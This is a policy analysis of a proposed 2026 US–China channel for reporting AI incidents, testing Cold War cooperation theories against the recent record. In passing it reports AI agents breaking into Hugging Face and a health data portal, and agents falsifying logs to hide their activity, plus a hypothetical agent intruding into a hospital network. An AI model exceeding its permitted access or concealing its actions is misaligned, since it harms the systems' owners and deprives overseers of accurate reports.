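People also study the hotline and the naval agreement because they lasted. A fairer sample would include failed cooperation, such as the 1977–78 US–Soviet talks on limiting forces in the Indian Ocean. Those talks concerned the same two navies, but the United States broke them off as the Soviet Union stepped up its involvement in the Horn of Africa. Regime theory and the plain explanation both predict this failure, because the talks had not yet produced an agreement and any limits might have favoured one side. The case still shows that naval matters were not generally protected from politics.

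The shortage of Soviet evidence makes the bureaucratic account hardest to test in the 1985 case. According to the State Department, Moscow decided to stay away, but it is not clear whether Soviet admirals supported the decision, argued against it or simply received an order. Records of how the decision was made would test the account better than another dozen successful reviews.

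## What each explanation predicts for a narrow AI safety arrangement

A new arrangement allows a fairer test than the old ones, because people can record each explanation's predictions before they know the outcome. The United States and China now have a candidate. In September 2026 Washington proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Days later their presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They also agreed to a wider dialogue, which would meet by November according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

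### The channel and two more demanding forms

Earlier in 2026, Karson and Koh sketched such a channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. A slow decline in a model's performance does not count.

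Suppose an American company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a Chinese hospital's network by mistake. The company tells an American agency, which sends Beijing a short message with the time, the systems affected and the steps taken. Chinese technicians can then shut the agent out, and Chinese leaders have some reason not to treat the intrusion as an attack. The existing lines between the two governments are poorly suited to sending such a message. The telephone link between the defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and Karson and Koh doubt that the people on the existing lines have the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is.

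Joint safety research would require more, since scientists from both countries would work together on projects such as tests for dangerous abilities. Limits on development go further still, because they would cap what either country may build. They fall outside the definition of a risk-reduction arrangement for the same reason SALT did. Chris McGuire, a former American official, has proposed such limits as one goal of the dialogue, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating it as a negotiation over them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the two presidents' understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, not what companies may build.

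### What rivals could share at least risk

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four dangers that bear on how much a government would give away under each form. Joint work might advance AI everywhere, including its harmful uses; help a rival catch up; expose secrets from other fields, such as the weak points of a power grid; or let a rival plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system. They then compared four areas of work.

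| Area | What the two sides would do | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security; a backdoor could let one side fake compliance | Less risky |
| Protocols | Write down shared procedures and definitions, including what counts as an AI incident | Governments could bend the standards to suit themselves | Less risky |
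| Infrastructure | Share computers or software for safety research | Either side could use them to build stronger AI | Riskier |
| Evaluations | Develop tests of what models can do | Techniques that draw out a model's full abilities can also improve it | Riskier |

An incident channel belongs mostly under protocols, since it needs shared definitions and forms and gives neither side access to the other's models. Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgements by reasoning through each area, and they did not weigh the benefits. Their ranking is also coarse because it groups all evaluations together, although a test for biased answers exposes very little and a test of how well a model can attack a power company may expose a lot. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which considers only American interests, similarly advises discussing incident reporting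 and risk management and being wary of sharing technical methods.

### Regime theory: shared fear and time to learn

In Jervis's account, rivals form a security regime when both fear the same danger and each believes the other does too. There are signs of fear on both sides. Karson and Koh point out that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics. They also think the limited release of Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, made the Trump administration take the risks more seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called in 2026 for constant work on measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to developing superintelligence, collected such statements to show that Beijing would cooperate, so they are not a balanced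 sample.

It is harder to say whether each side believes the other. Beijing may see American warnings about AI as an excuse for restricting chip sales, and Washington may suspect that Chinese calls for global governance are meant to reduce America's lead in AI.

Jervis also required that no major power believe expansion is the best way to make itself secure. The nearest equivalent for AI is the belief that safety comes from winning. McGuire argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. That is about the worst position for negotiating limits, because both sides can hope to win. It harms an incident channel much less, because neither country gets ahead by leaving a runaway agent unexplained.

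Time is the scarcer condition, because the naval agreement had seven years of practice behind it when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the AI channel starts with none. The United States and China also have few accidents in common to learn from. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both cases involved an American company's models, and neither hit China. Chinese officials may have concluded that the problem is America's, whereas Washington and Moscow both came away from the Cuban missile crisis seeing a shared danger.

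Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum close to what a regime theorist would recommend. It would settle definitions, exchange information routinely, establish notification procedures and review incidents. The reviews would serve the same purpose as the yearly naval meetings.

Karson and Koh's channel is voluntary, which makes it easier to accept but weakens the regime mechanism. Because no government has to send a notice, one that stays silent breaks no rule and does little damage to its reputation. The channel then lasts only while its benefits alone outweigh the burden of running it.

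Regime theory therefore predicts that officials will keep using the channel through the next serious crisis if the two sides have first agreed on definitions and held several reviews. If the crisis comes within the first year or so, they should stop using it. If a government dropped a mature channel over an unrelated quarrel, even though both sides had kept its rules, that would be strong evidence against the theory. A new channel that worked throughout a severe crisis would count against the theory's emphasis on learning.

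### Functionalism: knowledge that serves both safety and strength

The functionalist explanation requires technical work that the two sides can do together without affecting their rivalry. A bare notice that an incident has occurred nearly meets this condition, but most joint research does not, because knowledge that makes AI safer often makes it more capable too.

RAND describes several ways this happens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that score well. The method can teach a model to respect freedom or to repeat Communist Party ideology, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it improves performance as well as safety. A test of a model's hacking skill can also be used to train a model to hack. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient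 designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips.

Joint research might add to the danger even if it leaked nothing of military value, because people who trust a system more will use it for riskier jobs. American officials once declined to share nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk of a technology race, because competitors deploy immature systems sooner. One argument for sharing research anyway is that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American methods by themselves. RAND accepts this, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter if progress speeds up.

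Even an incident notice explaining how an agent got into a network reveals what the agent can do and which safeguards failed, and it may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Mitrany would not have expected the least technical topics to be the safest for rivals to cooperate on, but Ding's nuclear cases also suggest that they are. These topics still involve politics. Bucknall and colleagues warn that protocols could become more politicised than research, because governments use international standards to advance their own interests.

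Functionalism predicts that short factual notices will continue through political quarrels, while joint work on dangerous abilities will stop early. Cooperation may also spread, but only to neighbouring tasks such as agreeing on a common vocabulary for incidents. Whether the channel for notices survives depends largely on how soon each side would miss it. Officials will feel its loss within weeks if AI agents stray across the border every month, but may not notice if that happens once in five years. The theory fails if a government closes the channel over an unrelated quarrel while such incidents are frequent, or if joint research on dangerous abilities outlasts the channel.

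### Bureaucratic politics: who finds out first

The Straits Times reports that Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that one of the real questions about the hotline was "who sits at each end". Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. The Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the leading AI regulator. The State Department already runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre, so it has experience staffing such an office.

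The diplomats on each side lack technical knowledge and the technical agencies have their own problems, even though the two sides match on paper. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the American testing centre's yearly budget at 15 million dollars, against almost 90 million for its British counterpart. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. In China, the Cyberspace Administration shares oversight of AI with several ministries and commissions, and no central body specialises in AI safety.

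CAISI would gain staff, status and regular contact with Beijing from the channel. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gained similarly from its commission but was too weak to protect it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, an endorsement from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". It also notes that senior American officials turn over every four years, but treats mistrust and rivalry as the more fundamental obstacles.

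The biggest difference from the Cold War cases is the involvement of private companies. A US captain who had a near miss with a Soviet destroyer belonged to the navy that ran the agreement, whereas an engineer who finds that an AI agent has escaped works for a company that has to consider lawsuits, customers and investors. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that the White House accord on superintelligence does not require it either. According to RAND, all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting by January 2025.

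The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry group, makes the related point that managing these risks depends on getting timely information to the right people. A notice has to pass through several stages, and incidents can be lost at each. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company detects 80 per cent of serious incidents and reports half of those in time. Officials think 70 per cent of the reports are worth passing on, and the host agency sends 80 per cent of those. Only about 22 per cent of incidents then reach the other capital. A law that raised the companies' reporting rate to 90 per cent would lift the total to about 40 per cent. A busy and friendly channel could therefore still miss most of the incidents it was set up to report. Companies may also be mistaken about what happened. VOA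 reports that in the Hugging Face case the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

This explanation predicts that only a determined leader could stop the channel if each government gives it to one staffed agency that benefits from it and uses it every week. If a committee runs one end, replies from that end should be slow and lack detail even when relations are good. The theory would be much weaker if an office with no real owner answered promptly throughout a crisis because the leaders wanted it to, or if a leader closed a well-used channel and no agency objected.

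### Reciprocity: moves the other side can see

Tit-for-tat works only if each side can see the other's moves. A government can't tell that the other side failed to send notice of an incident unless it learns of the incident in some other way.

Slow detection makes cooperation harder, and the repeated game shows by how much. Suppose that a cheat escapes notice for k rounds, after which the victim stops cooperating for good. With the payoffs defined earlier, steady cooperation beats cheating from the start if

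wᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the right-hand side is 1/2. So w, the weight on the future, must be at least 0.5 if the victim notices a breach after one round, about 0.84 if it takes four rounds and about 0.94 if it takes twelve. If each round is a month, a government that can hide a breach for a year will keep its word only if it values next month at least about 94% as much as this one.

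This suggests that limits on development would be hard to sustain, because a government could gain a lot from a secret lead and might hide it for a long time. For the incident channel, the temptation to cheat depends on the incident. If an agent has broken into the other country's systems, the victim will probably notice, and admitting the accident is safer than being blamed for an attack. T is then no higher than R, as with the hotline. If the accident stayed inside one company's data centre, silence spares the government embarrassment and does it little harm. Reciprocity theorists should therefore expect governments to report accidents that cross the border, but few of the others.

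One proposal falls between a channel and a limit. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) takes the 1971 accord on nuclear accidents as a model and suggests that the two countries also announce major training runs, as the superpowers announced missile launches. Warning of a missile launch benefits both governments because the other side can see the launch and might mistake it for an attack. The case for announcing training runs is weaker, because they are largely invisible from outside and an announcement mainly shows a rival how far the country has progressed.

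Punishing a missing notice in kind is also awkward, because a government that withholds its own next notice makes its own accident more likely to look like an attack. A frustrated government may prefer to retaliate over something else, and chips are an obvious choice. Export controls and incident notices both concern AI, whereas the invasion of Afghanistan was a separate subject from safety at sea. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that in November 2026 the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI days after new American chip curbs.

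Karson and Koh expect that Beijing might demand concessions for joining. They think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal danger, because a government that itself needs the channel has little to gain from threatening to withhold cooperation.

A government might also pass off an attack as an accident. Karson and Koh would leave clear attacks by a state to other channels. That is sensible once everyone knows who was responsible, but nobody may know in the first few hours after an intrusion, when a message would help most.

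This explanation predicts that notices about incidents a government could have hidden should roughly balance over time, so if one side stops sending them, the other should soon stop too. That would be wrong if a government kept volunteering such notices for years while the other sent none. The explanation also predicts that the channel should survive a dispute over chips only if neither government makes its notices depend on the outcome. That would be wrong if one government did so and the other carried on exactly as before.

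### Where the explanations disagree about design

Most of Karson and Koh's design choices please one set of theorists and worry another.

| Design choice | Reason in favour | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Functionalism: little to quarrel about. Reciprocity: a clear boundary for punishment | Bureaucratic politics: too little work to keep an office alive |
| Voluntary notices | Functionalism: governments can join without settling a political argument | Regime theory: no rule to keep. Reciprocity: no clear breach to answer |
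| Routine use | Bureaucratic politics: staff, habits and recent examples. Regime theory: a record of good conduct | Functionalism: ordinary messages may stray into sensitive matters |
| Formal recognition | Regime theory: a public promise is harder to drop | Bureaucratic politics: leaders looking for something to cancel will know where to find it |
| Civilian hosts | Functionalism: distance from military rivalry | Bureaucratic politics: civilian agencies may carry less weight than armed forces |
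| Room to expand | Functionalism: cooperation can spread to neighbouring tasks | Haas's critique: a wider remit attracts political attention |

Formal recognition and low visibility conflict less than they seem to, because a government can agree to a formal text and keep the work under it routine, as both governments did with the naval agreement. A yearly visit by a large delegation gives a leader something to cancel, unlike a weekly message between duty officers. Karson and Koh recommend "provisions for renewal", and the US–Soviet record suggests that renewal should be automatic, so that neither government can end the channel by doing nothing.

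Routine use has the widest support. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, by a former American diplomat, warns that mechanisms can be agreed and then go unused. After the September agreement, IAPS recommended a standard text template for serious incidents. Officers could practise with the template every week, and its fixed fields would leave less room for careless disclosure than a conversation.

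The choice of civilian hosts is harder to defend with the Cold War evidence. Karson and Koh favour civilian hosts because political shocks may disrupt military contacts first, and Beijing has suspended military talks in past disputes. Yet the US–Soviet arrangement with the best record was between the two navies. Civilian hosts would probably attract less anger in a military crisis, but would probably also resist less if a leader turned against the channel. Godek and Elmgren propose using both, with military and civilian subgroups, seats for industry, and existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world.

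Giving industry seats in the arrangement would bring in the people who learn of incidents first, but it would also add offices that can delay a decision. Delay helped the naval reviews because they went ahead unless someone decided to cancel them. It could hold up an urgent notice, however, so a duty officer should be able to send one without asking every participant first.

### Objections to the Cold War analogy

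Critics object that Washington and Beijing are competing over AI, the technology they would be discussing, whereas Washington and Moscow were not competing over collisions between their ships. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, reply that nuclear technology was just as entangled in competition. The superpowers competed to sell reactors and sought military advantage from nuclear science while they signed arms agreements and ran a hotline.

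The reply works well for a communication channel, because hotline messages contained no reactor designs. It works less well for limits. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could badly hurt the other. China might likewise see a cap on AI as a way to keep it in second place.

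AI also changes quickly. A rule for destroyers can stay useful for decades, but Ruhl warns that measures tied to current AI capabilities may be relevant for only a few months. Negotiators can address this by defining incidents by their effects. An intrusion that shuts down a hospital will still matter in ten years, whatever kind of model caused it. Bucknall and colleagues similarly favour protocols that specify outcomes over ones that specify actions. Limits are harder to define by their effects. A cap on computing power, for example, becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less. Brundage and Werner describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched several leading American models with far less computing power.

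AI development also shows few outside signs. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show what a data centre is training. Hatz reports Baker's argument that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrate on the chips. Her review also cites Sastry and colleagues, who caution that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. They add that a developer can release a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which has no exact equivalent in the nuclear field. An incident channel needs much less verification, since the victim already has evidence of any accident that crosses the border.

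These objections are therefore strongest against limits, somewhat weaker against joint research and weakest against the channel. The objection that private companies control the technology is instead strongest against the channel, which works only if governments hear about accidents quickly. The US–Soviet cases don't answer this objection, because soldiers and officials controlled the ships and missiles. Hatz defends the nuclear analogy in general by arguing that it can also teach people what will not work. Here the analogy suggests that governments should first require domestic companies to report incidents.

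### Predictions for the three forms

Any test of these explanations should look at how officials use the channel, since the agreement's text could stay the same while nobody answers the messages. If nobody reports incidents through a voluntary channel, there may have been none, a government may have concealed them, or the channel may have stopped working. Regular test messages would at least show whether the channel still works.

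The most informative test would be a serious political crisis in the channel's first year, followed by an AI accident that crosses the border. Regime theory predicts that no notice would be sent, because the two sides would have had no time to build a track record. The simpler mutual-interest explanation predicts that a notice would be sent, because the crisis makes a misreading more dangerous. The bureaucratic explanation predicts that the outcome would depend on whether the desks have staff and whether the company has told anyone about the accident. The reciprocity explanation predicts that it would depend on whether either government has tied the channel to the crisis.

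| Explanation | Incident channel | Joint safety research | Limits on development | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security regimes | Lasts if it has agreed definitions and several years of reviews; goes quiet if a crisis comes first | Possible on verification, after years of smaller exchanges | Unlikely while both sides think they can win | A mature channel, with its rules intact, ends over an unrelated quarrel |
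| Functionalism | Lasts if notices stay factual and incidents are frequent | Stops early where the work reveals dangerous abilities | Fails, because limits cannot be separated from politics | Research on dangerous abilities outlasts the channel |
| Bureaucratic politics | Lasts if each end has one staffed agency, weekly traffic and companies that must report | Lasts only where a strong agency on each side wants the results | Agencies and companies that would lose from limits obstruct them | A channel with no real owner answers promptly in a crisis |
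| Tit-for-tat reciprocity | Lasts for accidents the other side would notice anyway, if neither government ties it to chips | Shrinks as each side holds back its best work | Fails unless breaches come to light quickly | One side volunteers notices of hidden incidents for years and gets none back |
| Mutual interest alone | Lasts while both governments fear that an accident will look like an attack | Lasts where neither side gains on the other | Possible only if both fear the race more than they fear losing it | The channel lapses while both governments still want it |

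## The US–China record against the predictions

Washington and Beijing have found it easier to set up crisis channels than to use them. In May 1999 NATO bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who did not speak to him for nearly a week. In April 2001 a US reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. Chinese officials did not answer American calls for hours. During the balloon incident of February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Jay Kimmel, the former American diplomat who wrote the ChinaTalk article on AI talks. China's defence ministry later said that the United States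 had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

None of these is strictly a failure of insulation, because each quarrel was about the incident itself. They are arguably worse, since the calls failed at the kind of moment crisis lines exist for. They also weaken the argument that a hotline needs no policing because neither side gains by switching it off. Chinese leaders seem to have withheld conversation to show anger, or delayed it until they had agreed among themselves what to say.

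August 2022 tested whether US–China cooperation was insulated from political disputes. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China called off military, law enforcement and climate talks, including the meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, the nearest US–China equivalent of the US–Soviet naval reviews. Those meetings did not resume until April 2024. Regime theorists should have expected the agreement to hold because it was twenty-four years old, though they can point out that it provided for meetings and contained no detailed rules for ships. Functionalism also fits poorly, since work on climate and drug trafficking stopped too. Reciprocity with linkage fits best, because Beijing had no equivalent reply to the visit and so retaliated in other areas.

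### Geneva, Lima and the lost year

US–China talks on AI grew out of a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and delegations from the two governments met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. A Chinese account, relayed by 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, describes the exchange as deep, professional and constructive, but also says China protested American restrictions on its AI sector.

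The Geneva talks support Haas's view that a subject is technical only while governments are content to treat it as technical. They also show how hard it is to separate AI safety from chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap".

Six months later, in Lima, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The plain mutual-interest explanation accounts for this agreement well, because neither government wanted a machine to make that decision and agreeing gave neither an advantage. But the agreement required no inspections, meetings or messages. Like the US–Soviet pledge of 1973, it could stay in effect for decades without anyone finding out whether it had changed anything.

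Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. There was no second round in 2025. The talks had met only once and had no fixed date or permanent staff, so they could lapse without anyone cancelling them. In 1981, another new administration hostile to its rival had kept the naval talks going, largely because a department proposed what it had done the year before. No office had an established routine of AI talks to repeat in 2025. This contrast is some of the best evidence in the US–China record for Allison's routines model, though a president who wanted AI talks could have held them without such a routine.

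Contacts between researchers continued. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, argues that they intensified. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. The two institutions published an English–Chinese glossary of AI terms in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Scientists from both countries met in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI systems that deceive people, and the US-based Safe AI Forum compared regulations with Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026.

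The essay gives three reasons for this resilience. Both countries face the same technical risks. No international scientific body assesses those risks as one does for climate change, so researchers do so themselves. The people involved also know one another, often from earlier jobs at the same few institutes. All three reasons fit the functionalist account and its later version about networks of experts.

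The source of funding may matter as much. Private foundations pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, so neither government has a budget to cut or a delegation to recall. The essay contrasts this with climate cooperation, which depended on presidents and shrank when Trump first took office. The drawback of this independence is that, according to the essay, no mechanism carries the glossary's definitions into the work of the American standards agency.

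The survival of these contacts does not refute the prediction that joint work on dangerous abilities would stop early, either. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from both countries agreed that AI should not copy itself without human approval or help develop weapons of mass destruction. Scientists can agree on such limits without explaining how a model might cross them.

### The agreement of September 2026

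Official interest returned before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel. At the time, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. The two presidents still announced a dialogue, which is consistent with Krasner's view that presidents can overrule the people below them.

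A regime theorist would call this learning from a shared scare. The Chinese side also shows signs of change. Its delegation in Geneva had treated loss of control as almost theoretical, but in Shenzhen in November 2026 Xi called for AI always to remain under human control. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December that self-improving AI systems were no longer only a theoretical possibility, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

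Other speakers there rejected calls from American company heads to slow development. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, preferred civil aviation's model of safety standards and compulsory incident reports. These experts spoke for themselves, but their views match the expectation that an incident channel would be easier to agree on than limits.

Better relations are another possible cause, besides learning. The two governments had agreed a trade truce in October 2025, and the May summit also produced a Board of Trade to manage commerce between them. Relations improved at the same time as new fears emerged, much as happened before the naval agreement of 1972.

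On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations (National Business Daily, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). The round also covered matched tariff cuts and an extension of earlier trade arrangements. The presidents then met in Washington, and the outcomes included an incident channel and a continuing dialogue, according to a fact sheet the White House released late on 25 September (*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026).

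Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the channel was part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade. Washington said both sides would call the technology under discussion "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Beijing said it respected the American wording but kept writing "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz reported that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. That gap is more serious than the difference in wording, which is harmless in itself.

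The agreement shows that a tense rivalry does not prevent new arrangements, but it is weak evidence for anything more. Kimmel mentions a suspicion among critics of Beijing that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as wanting something agreeable to announce after a difficult summit.

### Chips on Monday, a summit on Thursday

On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres outside China. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and Xi called for closer communication on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

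Reciprocity theory predicts this result if neither government makes cooperation on AI safety depend on chip exports. Chinese commentary had come fairly close to doing so. China Daily's 12 November editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports to China. But it concluded that the two sides should talk more, and did not make lifting the limits a condition.

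The meeting in Shenzhen is still poor evidence that AI safety was insulated. Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies and had little wish to lose his most important guest. He and Trump also had tariff cuts to protect. They would probably have met even if nobody had proposed an AI channel.

After the trip, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should never order major military action by itself. Speaking of the race for AI supremacy, he said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. His remark closely matches Mitrany's functionalist argument.

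But according to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, and they have not yet settled which operations count as major. Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

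An earlier agreement shows why the missing details matter. In 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets with the intent of helping its own companies. Kimmel describes that agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Yet it had a public text, while the new understanding rests on Bessent's account of a conversation. An American officer who suspected a breach would have trouble identifying which term China had broken. Regime theorists would expect little from such an understanding, and the record so far does not contradict them.

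### The meeting due in November

The two governments had said in September that their next exchange on AI would take place in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media commentary account, reported the likely agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing people involved in the negotiations. It said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions at the next meeting. It recommended that they agree on how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to report. It also called for other countries to have a voice.

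Bessent described partly different aims on 10 November. He wanted the two sides to share methods of testing models and to set up a direct way to warn of serious incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods are more sensitive than incident forms, so Washington was proposing to start by sharing riskier information than the warning channel required.

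As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the meeting. According to a Taiwanese news report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, they settled on 27 November and prepared for it as part of the trade consultations. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the meeting as due that month. There seems to have been no public confirmation by early December that it took place.

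The delegations may have met quietly or postponed the meeting by a few weeks. But China's Commerce Ministry had announced the September exchange within days, so silence after 27 November is weak evidence that the meeting did not happen on time. By contrast, the agriculture group of the new Board of Trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry described the results the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). That group had a definite task and exporters waiting for answers.

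By early December the public record of the AI channel looked like this:

| Feature | What was public |
|---|---|
| Political leads | Bessent and He Lifeng |
| Staff who would send and receive messages | Not announced |
| Definition of an incident | Not announced; Yuyuan Tantian put it on the November agenda |
| Duty to report | Bessent spoke of prompt warnings; no published rule required them |
| Action after a warning | Not announced |
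| Meetings | One in September; a second due in November, unconfirmed |
| Messages sent | None made public |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported the gaps in staffing, thresholds and responses. The two governments may have settled some of these details without announcing it. If the gaps are real, the channel lacks most of what regime theorists and scholars of bureaucracy think would protect it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would probably need its own technical staff.

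### A channel in the hands of trade negotiators

Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, and He Lifeng is his counterpart in the trade talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry does not appear to be in charge. When a reporter asked its spokeswoman Mao Ning on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, she suggested asking the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Karson and Koh had wanted diplomats to host the channel with help from technical agencies, but economic officials have taken the lead on both sides.

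In terms of bureaucratic politics, the channel has powerful sponsors but no obvious owner agency. Bessent has considerable influence. According to a Bloomberg report in Mint, Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule, though the Commerce Department issued it. Few American officials would be better placed to defend the channel in a White House argument, and his reputation as a China hawk may also protect it from charges of softness.

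A sponsor can leave, though, and Sullivan's dialogue did not outlast his time in office. The Treasury as a department would lose less without the channel than a navy would without rules against collisions, because most of its staff would do the same work if messages about AI stopped. It does have some stake, since it works with banks on cyber security and a runaway AI agent could get into their systems.

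High rank also makes the channel conspicuous. In the earlier calculation, p was the chance that leaders consider stopping an arrangement and q the chance that they then overrule its owner. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a cabinet-level sponsor on each side keeps q down to 0.2, but a place on every summit agenda raises p to 0.9. Each government then has an 82 per cent chance of keeping the arrangement through a crisis, and there is a 67 per cent chance that both do. With obscure offices on both sides, a p of 0.3 and a q of 0.4 would raise those chances to 88 and 77 per cent. A strong defender may therefore not make up for the attention he brings to the arrangement.

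Issue linkage raises a different worry because the people who discuss AI incidents also bargain over tariffs, rare earths and chips. Either side could trade an AI meeting for concessions on those issues. Before the September summit, Kimmel advised leaving export controls to the economic channels so that they would not disrupt safety talks, but the two governments have since put the safety talks into the economic channel.

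There is a case for linking the AI dialogue to the trade talks. The trade consultations already had lead officials, dates and the leaders' attention, and the AI dialogue might not have started so quickly without them. Both countries also want the tariff cuts, which gives them a reason to keep meeting. Linkage should help the AI dialogue as long as trade relations are tolerable, but a collapse of the trade talks could end it even if no one had decided it was a bad idea.

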